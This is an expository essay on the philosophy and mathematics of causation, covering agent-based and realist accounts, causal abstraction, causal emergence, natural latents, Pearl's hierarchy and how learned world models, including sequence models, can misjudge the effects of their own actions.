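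Sensors alone would not be enough for a Mars rover to learn what causes what. Its light and temperature readings rise and fall together, but Milburn and Shrapnel argue that this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. A rover that could shade itself or switch on a lamp would have better evidence of causation.

They admit one gap, which Price pointed out. Their agent can learn by acting at random, so it never has to deliberate in Ramsey's sense. But random action may be enough for many practical purposes, as when an experimenter holds the barometer needle down on randomly chosen days.

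### A Bayesian reduction of causal claims

In *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, a talk at the University of Pittsburgh, Mohseni (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that statements about interventions reduce to statements about probability. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues claimed in 2022 to have proved that this reduction is impossible in structural causal models. Mohseni and his colleagues challenge this proof and propose a theorem about causal learning in the style of the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

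De Finetti showed that someone who thinks the order of a series of coin tosses does not matter will bet as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. The bias can then be read as a summary of the person's expectations rather than an extra fact about the coin. A causal version of this result would presumably treat an unknown causal graph as a summary of what a person expects to follow from interventions.

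Records of barometer readings and storms alone fit two models that disagree about interventions. Ordinary conditional probabilities can express that difference if the records also note whether anyone was holding the needle, and if people hold it without regard to the weather. A storm then has probability 0.66 given a low reading when nobody has touched the needle, and 0.31 given a low reading when someone is holding it in place. Reducing causation to such probabilities would remove causes from the list of basic concepts, but it would not make passive records any more informative. Someone would still need correct expectations about needles that people hold.

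### Is causality only "in the map"?

Members of the internet forum LessWrong often call a person's model of the world the map, and the world itself the territory. Worley's *No Causation without Reification* claims that causality has never existed in the territory. Worley accepts that we pick out some feature of the territory and call it causality, but thinks people forget that they picked it out. Worley warns that designers of an AI system might wrongly assume it will share their notion of cause and effect.

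A commenter objected that if causality is only in the map because we need concepts to describe it, the same is true of everything else we have concepts for, such as apples and atoms. Worley accepts this and applies the point to cups and atoms, so the argument gives us no special reason to distrust causal models. Russell and Norton argue more specifically that physics describes masses and forces but has no similar place for causes.

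A resistor is a better test of whether causal direction depends on us. Suppose a current of 1 milliamp flows through a 1-kilohm resistor with 1 volt across it. Ohm's law, V = IR, gives no causal direction between voltage and current. An engineer will say that the voltage causes the current if the supply holds the voltage at 1 volt, but that the current causes the voltage if the supply holds the current at 1 milliamp. The readings are the same in both circuits until someone replaces the resistor with one of a different resistance.

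| | Supply holds voltage at 1 V | Supply holds current at 1 mA |
|---|---|---|
| 1-kilohm resistor | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 1 mA |
| 2-kilohm resistor | 1 V, 0.5 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |

The whole circuit, including the supply, determines the causal direction, although the resistor and Ohm's law alone do not. Because the resistor is the same in both circuits, people may at first seem to impose the direction themselves. But the table describes what the circuits do, and an engineer who assumes the wrong direction will predict the wrong readings for the new resistor. People choose which part of the world to describe and which changes to ask about, but not what those changes would do.

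### Circularity and objectivity

To act seems to mean to cause something to happen. If so, an account of causes in terms of action is circular. Price and Peter Menzies have replied that people learn what acting is from experience, starting in early childhood, and do not need a theory of causes first. Ramsey's version avoids the word "cause" by using the rule that my choice is probabilistically irrelevant to the past.

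A critic can then ask why I should follow that rule. If the answer is that choices do not cause past events, the argument is circular again. Price thinks Ramsey had in mind a conflict between knowledge and free choice, because I cannot sensibly treat a decision as already known while I am still making it. This reason does not mention causes, but it is less convincing when someone else can predict the decision well, as in Newcomb's problem.

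Cartwright's malaria example raises a different difficulty. Spraying oil on the swamps would have worked whatever the canal builders believed, so effective strategies seem objective. A perspectivalist can accept this. Whether a shop is on your left depends on which way you face, but you can still be wrong about it. Similarly, whether oil counts as a means of preventing malaria may depend on there being agents who act towards the future, but not on what those agents believe.

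Woodward objects that theories of this kind give human action a special status. Milburn and Shrapnel reply that their agent need not be human, or even alive. This answers the objection about humans, but their account still makes causal relations depend on the records inside some agent. Most people think earthquakes toppled trees before anything could keep such records. Perspectivalists have to say that those earthquakes count as causes because an agent in the right place could have used similar events as means to an end.

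### Papineau's account without agents

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, tries to explain causal direction without mentioning agents. He starts with a system of equations in which each quantity depends on earlier ones and on its own random factor. He proposes that the equations describe causes if they express laws and the random factors are independent of one another.

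A simplified version of his example illustrates the idea. Weight and anxiety both raise blood pressure, and separate coin tosses decide whether each is high. The blood pressure level is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are high. If we reverse the arrows, the blood pressure level comes first and separately determines weight and anxiety. But when the level is 1, exactly one of the two must be high, so the random factor behind weight has to be coordinated with the one behind anxiety, and the factors are no longer independent.

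Someone could restore independence in the reversed system by adding an arrow from weight to anxiety. Papineau accepts that people can contrive such systems, but he rules them out with further conditions, such as that a system must still work when more quantities are added. The barometer shows why this condition helps. Suppose some barometers have stiff needles, and stiffness affects the reading but is unrelated to the pressure. If the reading controlled the pressure, stiffness would normally be correlated with the pressure too. Since it isn't, we can infer without moving any needles that the pressure affects the reading, provided there are no hidden common causes.

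His account also gives the right arrows for the resistor. If people keep changing the resistor and the supply's setting independently, then with the voltage-holding supply, voltage is independent of resistance, and current depends on voltage and resistance. With the current-holding supply, current is independent of resistance, and voltage depends on current and resistance.

Papineau denies that we can explain causation through action, because actions are often correlated with other causes of their results. Wealthy parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and wealth also helps children in exams. Exam results at these schools therefore exaggerate the schools' effect, even though parents chose the schools deliberately. A defender of Price can answer that a parent choosing a school already knows how wealthy the family is, and should compare similarly wealthy families. But parents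 may not know everything that influences their choice, and Papineau can explain what they would need to compare without appealing to how the choice feels to them.

His account also has weaknesses. It assumes that suitable laws with independent factors underlie every case of causation, and he only outlines why they should. He suspects that the independence has the same source as the growth of entropy, which would make causation a feature of large-scale systems. Like Price, he does not look for causes in the fundamental laws. They disagree about whether an agent's standpoint is part of what makes a causal claim true or only explains why agents care about the claim.

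### Models learned from a different standpoint

On either account, a model that predicts storms on 66 per cent of the days when someone holds the needle down is wrong. A learned world model can therefore have a mistaken causal structure even if perspectivalism is true. Perspectivalism does suggest that two models can have different arrows without either being mistaken, because the systems that learned them could sense and change different things. A robot that can only move barometer needles may learn that they don't affect the weather but learn nothing about what moves them. A robot with a pump and a sealed chamber can learn that pressure moves the needle.

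A model can fail in a situation unlike the one in which the system learned it. A system that has worked only with constant-voltage supplies might learn that voltage causes current, and predict that doubling the resistance will halve the current. That prediction will fail if an engineer connects a constant-current supply, although the model was correct for the earlier circuits.

Systems trained only on recordings are in a more difficult position because they have the equivalent of sensor records but no record of their own actions. Like the network that learned to brake from recordings of a driver, they have to learn from other people's actions, and the recordings may not show the reasons for those actions. In the aching joints example, such a system would learn 60 per cent, which is the wrong number for predicting what a push would do.

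## The view that causes are real at higher levels of description

A complete description of the air, molecule by molecule, need not mention air pressure. Some philosophers accept this and still hold that pressure is real and that low pressure really causes storms. On their view, a pattern is real if using it lets us describe the world more briefly and predict it better than the alternatives do. Causes could then be real in meteorology, medicine and economics even if Russell was right that fundamental physics has no place for them.

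### Patterns that shorten a description

The idea comes from a dispute about whether beliefs exist. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity. These are only mathematical points, but physicists use them to calculate the effects of real forces. He contrasts them with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but has no use in science.

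He makes the contrast more precise with six pictures, each made of ten rows of 90 dots. In each row, a program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars, and it added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Anyone can send a picture dot by dot, using 900 bits, but sending the rule and a list of exceptions may take fewer. If noise has flipped nine dots, the position of each takes about 10 bits, so the whole message needs not much more than 100. If noise has flipped a quarter of the dots, even the shortest list takes about 730 bits. If it has flipped half, the list saves nothing, and nobody could tell the picture from random dots.

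Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People would miss the bars in his dot images if they saw the same data as a string of digits, and creatures with other senses might notice patterns that people miss. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that people learn their internal models of the world by extracting such patterns from what they sense. A network trained to predict could learn in much the same way, because anything that improves predictions of data can also be used to compress them.

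But compression does not distinguish causes from other patterns. In the barometer example, storms come on 31 per cent of days, and a year's record of them takes about 326 bits to store, or only about 251 for someone who already has the barometer readings. The link between reading and storm is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's test, although barometers do not cause storms. The rival model, in which barometers do cause storms, saves exactly as many bits as the correct one. A realist about causes needs a stricter test, which has to involve what happens when someone intervenes.

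### Causes outside fundamental physics

Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, apply the idea of real patterns to Russell's attack on causation. They found the word "cause" in 8,288 documents from less than eight years of the journal *Science*, so working scientists had hardly given it up. They suspect that Russell was right about fundamental physics, but think he was wrong to let physics alone decide what exists. They think scientific practice supports a weaker rule, under which economists and biologists may not contradict what physicists broadly agree on, but physicists may contradict economists.

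They also tighten the criterion for a real pattern. It must be projectible, meaning an observer could use it to draw conclusions about cases not yet seen. It must encode some structure more efficiently than the dot-by-dot description does, and the observer must be unable to track some aspect of that structure without it. The observer need only be physically possible. Economic patterns, for example, may pass this test only on the surface of the Earth and only since life began. Physicists could not find them by looking for regularities that hold everywhere, though physics helps to explain where they are possible.

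Ross developed this position with the philosopher James Ladyman in their book *Every Thing Must Go*. They defend ontic structural realism, roughly the view that science discovers a structure of relations, including facts about what could and could not happen, rather than a stock of tiny building blocks. If so, pressure can exist without being one of the building blocks.

An objection associated with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim is that higher-level causes add nothing to lower-level ones. If the motions of the molecules are enough to produce the storm, then low pressure is either just those motions or a superfluous second cause. Ross and Spurrett reply that the argument assumes the world is built from small independent parts, an assumption that quantum physics no longer supports. They add that anyone who accepts both Kim's argument and Russell's must conclude that there are no causes at all,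 because physics would exclude higher-level causes and contain none itself.

Their realism is qualified. They call causation an "epistemic book-keeping device" for agents whose experience has a direction in time, which sounds much like Price. But they also think scientists find real patterns by looking for causes, because entropy increases in our part of the universe and so sources of influence differ reliably from the things they influence. This leaves open how to tell a sound higher-level causal claim from an unsound one.

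### When a coarse model agrees with a finer one

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed a formal test. Start with a detailed causal model of some variables X, such as the motions of the roughly 10²² molecules in a litre of gas. A function τ summarises each detailed state, for example by giving its temperature and pressure. A second function, ω, translates each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on a coarse model of the summary variables Y. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i under consideration,

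τ(P(X | do(i))) = P(Y | do(ω(i))).

If we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result, as on the left, we must get the same probabilities as when we summarise the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model, as on the right.

Every coarse intervention must also correspond to an intervention one could make in the detailed model. And if one detailed intervention only adds to another, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. Without this second condition, leaving the detailed system alone could count as intervening on the coarse one.

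Suppose two heaters warm a room, and each extra unit of heat from either raises the temperature by 0.1 degrees. Ten more units raise it by 1 degree, whichever heater they come from, so "total heat" is a legitimate cause. If one heater has twice the effect of the other, the effect of ten more units depends on how they are split between the heaters, and a model that includes only the total cannot predict a single temperature change. More generally, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in linear systems, averages can stand in for their components if every component of the cause has the same total effect.

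Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the test with an election. A campaign can broadcast either or both of two advertisements to 99 voters. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond alike. A coarse model keeps only the three group totals and the winner. It works as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. If someone bribes one voter, it is unclear what the corresponding intervention in the coarse model would be.

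Beckers and Halpern also argue that the test is too easy to pass, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can hide important differences between two models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which a coarse model still passes after the causal relation between two of its variables has gone. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω, so a modeller who has decided how to summarise states can no longer choose how to translate interventions. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) describes this requirement as a way of ruling out the counterintuitive cases.

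A higher-level description rarely matches the causal behavior of the lower-level system exactly. For example, a few unusual arrangements of molecules have the same pressure as ordinary air but would move a barometer's needle quite differently a moment later. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends causal abstraction to models that agree only approximately. Researchers also use such mappings between levels to interpret neural networks.

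### Total cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms, LDL and HDL. In a standard example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Suppose, with an invented formula, that

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL.

Now raise total cholesterol by 10. The effect on risk depends on which kind rises.

| Change | Total cholesterol | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| HDL rises by 10 | +10 | −10 |
| Each rises by 5 | +10 | +5 |
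| LDL rises by 10 | +10 | +20 |

The change in risk can be anything from −10 to +20 if neither kind falls, and the formula puts no limit on it if one kind can fall while the other rises.

Total cholesterol can still be a good predictor. Suppose people whose total is 10 higher than their neighbours' have, on average, 8 more units of LDL and 2 more of HDL. Their risk is then 14 higher on average, so an insurer could safely use the total to set premiums. But it would not be a safe basis for choosing a drug, because a drug that lowered the total by removing 10 units of HDL would raise the risk by 10.

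Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a version with probabilities. HDL is high in 20 per cent of people and LDL in 40 per cent, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if only HDL is high and 0.8 if only LDL is high. In the population, people with medium totals therefore have heart disease with probability

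(0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61,

where 0.12 and 0.32 are the shares of people with only HDL high and only LDL high. But someone who sets the total to medium could produce 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how they do it.

A randomised trial would not necessarily expose the problem. It would estimate the effect of the one treatment it used, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show how much the estimate depended on that treatment. Another trial with a different diet could find the opposite effect. Rubenstein and colleagues report that past experiments did conflict in this way, with some finding that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others finding that it reduced heart disease.

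Total cholesterol is an illusory causal variable in the exact sense that no coarse model containing only the total and the risk can pass the consistency test, because two interventions on LDL and HDL can produce the same total but different risks. This result depends on Beckers and Halpern's rule. Without it, a modeller could translate a diet that fixes both LDL and HDL as an intervention that fixes both the total and the risk, and the coarse model would pass without predicting anything about risk.

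This fault differs from that of the rival barometer model, which wrongly predicts how often storms will come if the needle is held down. The correct answer is 31 per cent of days. There is no correct answer to how a person's risk will change if they raise their total cholesterol by 10 until someone specifies how they will raise it. The problem is the variable itself, so reversing or deleting an arrow would not help.

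The obvious fix is to split total cholesterol into LDL and HDL. One could also keep the total and limit the interventions. If the only available drug raises LDL and HDL in a ratio of 3 to 1, a rise of 10 in the total always means 7.5 more LDL and 2.5 more HDL, and the risk rises by 12.5. The model is then reliable as long as no other drug becomes available.

Whether a summary variable is a genuine cause can depend on which effect is being considered. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, a medium level of total cholesterol gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whether HDL or LDL is high, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone.

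A system trained to predict heart disease from records might well form an internal variable like total cholesterol, particularly if the records never separated LDL from HDL. That variable would help an insurer predict risk, but a doctor who used it to choose treatments could harm patients.

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the bolder claim that causes can be stronger at a higher level than at a lower one. He and his colleagues introduced this theory, called causal emergence, in 2013. Its original measure is effective information, which *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) defines as the mutual information between an experimenter's interventions and their effects. The experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often, and effective information is the number of bits the resulting state carries about the one that was set. It is high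 when each state reliably leads to one outcome and different states lead to different outcomes.

Take a machine with four states. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C. From D, it stays in D. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, all four outcomes are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 2 bits. Knowing that the machine was set to A, B or C leaves log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty, and knowing that it was set to D leaves none. The effective information is therefore

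2 − ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Grouping A, B and C into one state called "restless" gives a coarse machine with two states, each always followed by itself. Its effective information is 1 bit. The grouping has removed the noise, and in Hoel's terms the coarse description has stronger causal relationships than the original one.

The main criticism is that the whole gain in this example comes from changing how often the experimenter tries each intervention. Trying each one equally often means setting D a quarter of the time in the detailed calculation but half the time in the coarse one. If the experimenter sets D half the time in the detailed machine too, its figure also rises to 1 bit. If they set D a quarter of the time in the coarse machine, its figure falls to 0.81 bits.

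*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, reports the objection that there is no empirical basis for preferring equal frequencies to any others. It also reports the philosopher Joe Dewhurst's argument that Hoel has found a kind of causal explanation, not a new causal power. The survey adds that some ways of grouping states lead to ambiguity. Averaging can hide this ambiguity, as in the example of total cholesterol. Setting the total to medium by each method half the time gives a 0.45 probability of heart disease, but neither method produces that probability on its own.

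*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) answers that the frequencies need not come from an experimenter, because a natural source of input may drive a system through some states more often than others. It also says that a system has a causal capacity, which is the most that any choice of frequencies can achieve. For the four-state machine this is 1 bit, and the coarse description achieves it with equal frequencies.

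Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence under all of them. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one formula, though it does not by itself settle how often to try each intervention. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel concedes that relying on effective information left the first version of his theory incomplete, and argues that the measure underestimates emergence.

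A realist about higher-level causes does not need causal emergence. Pressure can be a real cause of storms because a model that includes it correctly predicts the effects of interventions, whether or not the causal relationships in that model are stronger than those among molecules.

### Natural latents

If higher-level patterns are really in the world, we might expect different learners to find the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when this is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment, and their models give identical probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable that explains why the observations are related. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

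The answer is that her variable, Λ, must satisfy two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the two observations carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Bob's variable must determine the value of Alice's. Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, so it contains everything the two observations share. That includes the value of Alice's variable, because by redundancy each observation reveals it.

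The guarantee also fails without redundancy. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be computable from X₁, and by the same argument from X₂.

In the barometer example, air pressure satisfies mediation but not redundancy. After a low reading, there is still about a one-in-five chance that the pressure is normal, and a storm is not conclusive evidence of low pressure either. So someone who predicts readings and storms perfectly is not guaranteed to have a concept of pressure. The rival model does not include pressure and uses the reading itself to explain the connection.

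With more instruments, pressure becomes very nearly a natural latent. Suppose two nearby towns always have the same pressure, each has eleven barometers, and each barometer errs independently on 10 per cent of days. The majority reading in a town is wrong on only about 3 days in 10,000, so either town's barometers are almost enough to determine the pressure. Any model that fully explains why the towns' readings agree must then contain something from which one can calculate the pressure, at least approximately.

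Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results hold despite small errors of this kind. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

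The theorem's conditions are still demanding. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X₁ always matches some feature of X₂, and the observations are otherwise independent. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature comes close to meeting this condition for two portions that are far apart, but nearby portions may share more than their temperature. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and on the probabilities of both. Even then, the translation runs only one way unless Bob's variable is also natural, because his may contain extra detail. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the translation.

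It also doesn't determine the direction of causation. Alice may think that pressure moves the needles in both towns, while Bob thinks that the needles in the first town control the pressure, which moves those in the second. Both models satisfy mediation, and Alice and Bob can each translate the other's pressure variable perfectly. But they disagree about what would happen if someone held down the needles in the first town. Natural latents could help two agents agree on what they are talking about before they agree on how those things are causally related.

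### Which level is privileged, and for whom?

If models of molecules, pressure and weather fronts all pass the consistency test, the test does not identify one of them as the true level. Rubenstein and colleagues say that there is no "correct" model, and they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. A realist can accept that several levels are real at once. Ross and Spurrett hold that physics has special authority because the other sciences may not contradict it, but that it is not the only science that describes what exists.

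On this view, too many things may turn out to be real. The philosopher James McAllister points out that empirical data exhibit many patterns, and asks how we could tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. If a pattern is real because it compresses the data, then the link between barometers and storms is real. Requiring consistency under intervention excludes that link as a causal claim, but still admits every model that only relabels the variables of a good model, and many summaries that nobody would want. People therefore have to choose among real patterns according to what they need.

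This suggests that higher-level causes may depend on the observer after all. Dennett admits that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. Beckers and Halpern write that whether a difference between two models is inessential depends partly on who is judging. The modeller also decides which interventions to consider, and that choice determines whether total cholesterol qualifies as a higher-level cause.

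Ross and Spurrett reply that their criterion depends only on what physically possible observers could project, not on what anyone does project. Earthquakes could therefore topple trees before anyone existed to notice. But Price's supporters can give nearly the same answer by appealing to agents who could have been there, so the two views are closer than they may seem. The main remaining difference is that the realist's possible observer only has to detect a pattern and extrapolate from it, while Price's possible agent has to decide what to do.

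I think a better reply is that people's interests determine which question they ask, but not its answer. A cardiologist can choose to study heart disease, measure total cholesterol and consider only drugs already on the market. Once she has made these choices, whether intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening is a matter of fact. A colleague who also wants to compare diets may reject total cholesterol as a cause where the cardiologist accepts it, but the two can still agree about what every drug and diet would do.

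## Acting when the evidence leaves the causal structure open

Two cardiologists can agree on what every drug and diet would do only if someone has established those effects. Often nobody has, and the evidence fits several causal structures that imply different effects of acting. A predictivist would then keep using the model for decisions that need only a forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella, and leave the causal question alone. A causalist would want an answer before anyone intervenes. Neither approach is enough for someone who has to decide today whether to intervene, for example by moving a barometer's needle.

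### What observation cannot settle

The barometer records fit two models that disagree about interventions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is the normal case. The paper treats Pearl's three kinds of question (seeing, doing and imagining) as three layers of facts about a structural causal model. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the true model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem states that collapse almost never happens.

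"Almost never" here means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of having a collapse, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half. Models with a collapse do exist. For example, if a coin toss decides whether a switch is up and a lamp copies the switch, experiments settle every question about what would have happened otherwise. But there are no exceptions for the step from observing to intervening, because for every model there is another that assigns the same probabilities to the observations but gives a different result for some intervention.

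The proof builds the rival. If some of the variables depend on one another, a single hidden factor that drives all of them can produce the same records with no arrows between them. If no variable depends on any other, the rival contains an effect that leaves no trace. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half the patients take a treatment, and half of each group recover. The records suggest that the treatment does nothing. But they could also have come from four equally common types of patient:

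| What the records show | Would the patient recover if treated? |
|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | Yes |
| Treated, did not recover | No |
| Untreated, recovered | Yes |
| Untreated, did not recover | Yes |

Treating everyone would then raise recovery from 50 to 75 per cent. This does not appear in the records because everyone the treatment would have saved went untreated.

Describing the world more coarsely doesn't solve the problem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* extends the theorem to models of summary variables, such as air pressure, and shows that a coarse model can match everything observed in a detailed system and still mispredict the effects of interventions.

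*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on probabilities over models, so it avoids the objection that "probability zero" carries little weight because nature doesn't draw its mechanisms at random. It proves that if an assumption is strong enough to let us derive all counterfactuals (what would have happened under different conditions) from experiments, no statistical test can verify it, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. Suppose half of all patients recover whether or not they take a drug, and the other half never recover. Now suppose the drug saves a tenth of patients and prevents recovery in another tenth, while the rest are split evenly between those who always recover and those who never do. In both cases half of each group in a trial recovers, so no trial can tell a useless drug from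 one that helps some people and harms others.

### What assumptions and experiments add

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite their theorem. Much of the field works out which assumptions allow it. Two common ones are that there are no hidden common causes and that separate influences never cancel out exactly, which is called faithfulness. Under both assumptions, researchers can use observational data to learn which variables are directly connected in the causal graph and the direction of some of the arrows. According to Ibeling and Icard, experiments can then always identify the rest of the graph.

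Stronger assumptions can make experiments unnecessary. The records alone determine the whole model if there are no hidden common causes, every effect is proportional to its causes, and the random factors do not follow a bell curve. In Papineau's blood pressure example, we can detect reversed arrows because they require the coin tosses to be coordinated. With bell curves instead of coin tosses, a reversed equation between two variables can fit just as well as the original.

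An experiment replaces some of these assumptions with evidence, but only about the interventions it tests. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented disease that 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet 25 per cent of patients would survive if doctors gave everyone the drug, and 40 per cent would if they gave it to nobody. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have.

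Under the doctors' existing practice, 44 per cent of patients survive, and fewer would survive if the drug were withdrawn. A trial that compared treating everyone with treating nobody would still suggest withdrawing it. A trial that recorded the symptom would lead to the better policy of treating exactly the patients who have it, which would raise survival to 47 per cent.

### Recovering the variables from images

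In these examples, people already know which variables to ask about, but a system that learns from camera images also has to find them. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that one predictive method can find them under certain conditions.

The method, LeJEPA, trains a network to summarise observations as lists of numbers. Training makes the summaries similar within each pair of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. The network could achieve this by giving every frame the same summary, so a second part of the training keeps the summaries spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

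Suppose the world has a list of hidden variables z, each of which follows a bell curve and changes from one moment to the next by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh bell-shaped noise. An unknown process turns z into images. Klindt and colleagues prove that if training succeeds completely, the network's summary is Qz, where Q only rotates or reflects the true variables.

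Any distortion would make the summary less stable over time. A summary proportional to a hidden variable has a correlation of ρ between the two frames, while a quadratic component has a correlation of only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a summary whose variance is 90 per cent linear and 10 per cent quadratic has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891. Training pushes the correlation towards 0.9, which only an undistorted summary can reach.

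They also prove that, among worlds whose variables change independently with added noise, the guarantee holds only when the variables follow bell curves. In a simulation of a robot arm with two joints, networks trained on positions sampled at random from a bell curve recovered the joint angles with an R² of up to 0.95. Networks trained on the arm's movements as it pursued goals never exceeded an overall R² of 0.5. A robot pursuing goals visits a narrow range of positions, so a network may learn less about what the world consists of from its records than from those of a robot that moves at random.

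Successful recovery is useful for planning. If the planning objective does not change under rotation, as with the distance to a goal, the best plan in the network's coordinates is also the best plan in the true ones. In the arm simulation, straight-line plans from the network trained on bell-shaped data were about as short as plans made with the true joint angles.

This is a real advance in identifying the variables, but it does not settle the causal structure. Q may mix the variables. If the true variables were pressure and temperature, the network might represent their sum and their difference. *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up, explains that no test of how the summaries are distributed can undo this, because a round bell-shaped cloud looks the same after any rotation. Raising "pressure plus temperature" would then be as ambiguous as raising total cholesterol. The theorem also assumes that each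 variable evolves independently, which rules out causal arrows between them. Klindt and colleagues say that a system must still learn the effects of actions, and they leave causal graphs to later work.

Kori and Russo's *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (August 2026) argues that the phrase "world model" conflates three things: a predictor of what comes next, a representation that turns observations into variables, and a causal model that gives the effects of interventions. The paper considers a robot that pushes blocks around a table. It counts the robot's predictions as effects of acting only if the data include every action of interest in every relevant state and, as Nayebi also required, no hidden factor influenced both the choice of action and the result. If a human operator pushed the red block only after checking, off camera, that the path was clear, the robot would overestimate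 how well pushing works.

Kori and Russo also work out when differences between models are harmless. For example, two models might use opposite internal labels for the red and blue blocks. If the predicted effects, the actions and the goals are all swapped in the same way, both models lead to the same behaviour. Models with different causal arrows may fit the same observations but still lead to different behaviour, because they can predict different effects for the same action. The paper presents a framework without a training method or experiments, and it does not cover hidden common causes.

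### A model that mistakes its choices for evidence

Sequence models, such as language models, learn to continue recorded sequences. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong when the model starts to act. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

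The model correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When it has to choose for itself, nothing favors either box, so it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, although the chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, and the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence.

In Pearl's notation, the model uses P(prize | box), which is 1, but choosing a box requires P(prize | do(box)), which is ½. The recordings do not determine the second number, because they would look identical if some mechanism placed the prize in whichever box a player chose. In that case, the model's certainty would be justified.

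The mistake can grow over a series of actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The recorded expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each other lever 10 per cent. Seeing the expert pull lever 3 therefore multiplies the odds that lever 3 is best, rather than lever 1, by 6, and seeing that pull lose divides those odds by 3. A model that treats its own pulls as if they were the expert's will double the odds on lever 3 after pulling it and losing.

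In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, this model got stuck on a bad lever. When the researchers treated its pulls as interventions, which removes the factor of 6, it settled mainly on the best lever in all three runs.

A language model may make the same mistake with its own text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses there are cheeseburgers on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that there are. The problem is slight when the other evidence is informative, as when the menu is in the conversation. One remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert reveal what they would have done in its place. The researchers considered the problem unsolved when the model learns from recordings alone. More recordings do not help, because each one still leaves out what the expert knew.

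### Learning how to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) got a more hopeful result in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their agents also learned only by imitating recordings of an expert, but this expert started each task by experimenting. Each task had five variables connected by a new causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn, watched what happened to the others, and then chose the best way to raise a target variable.

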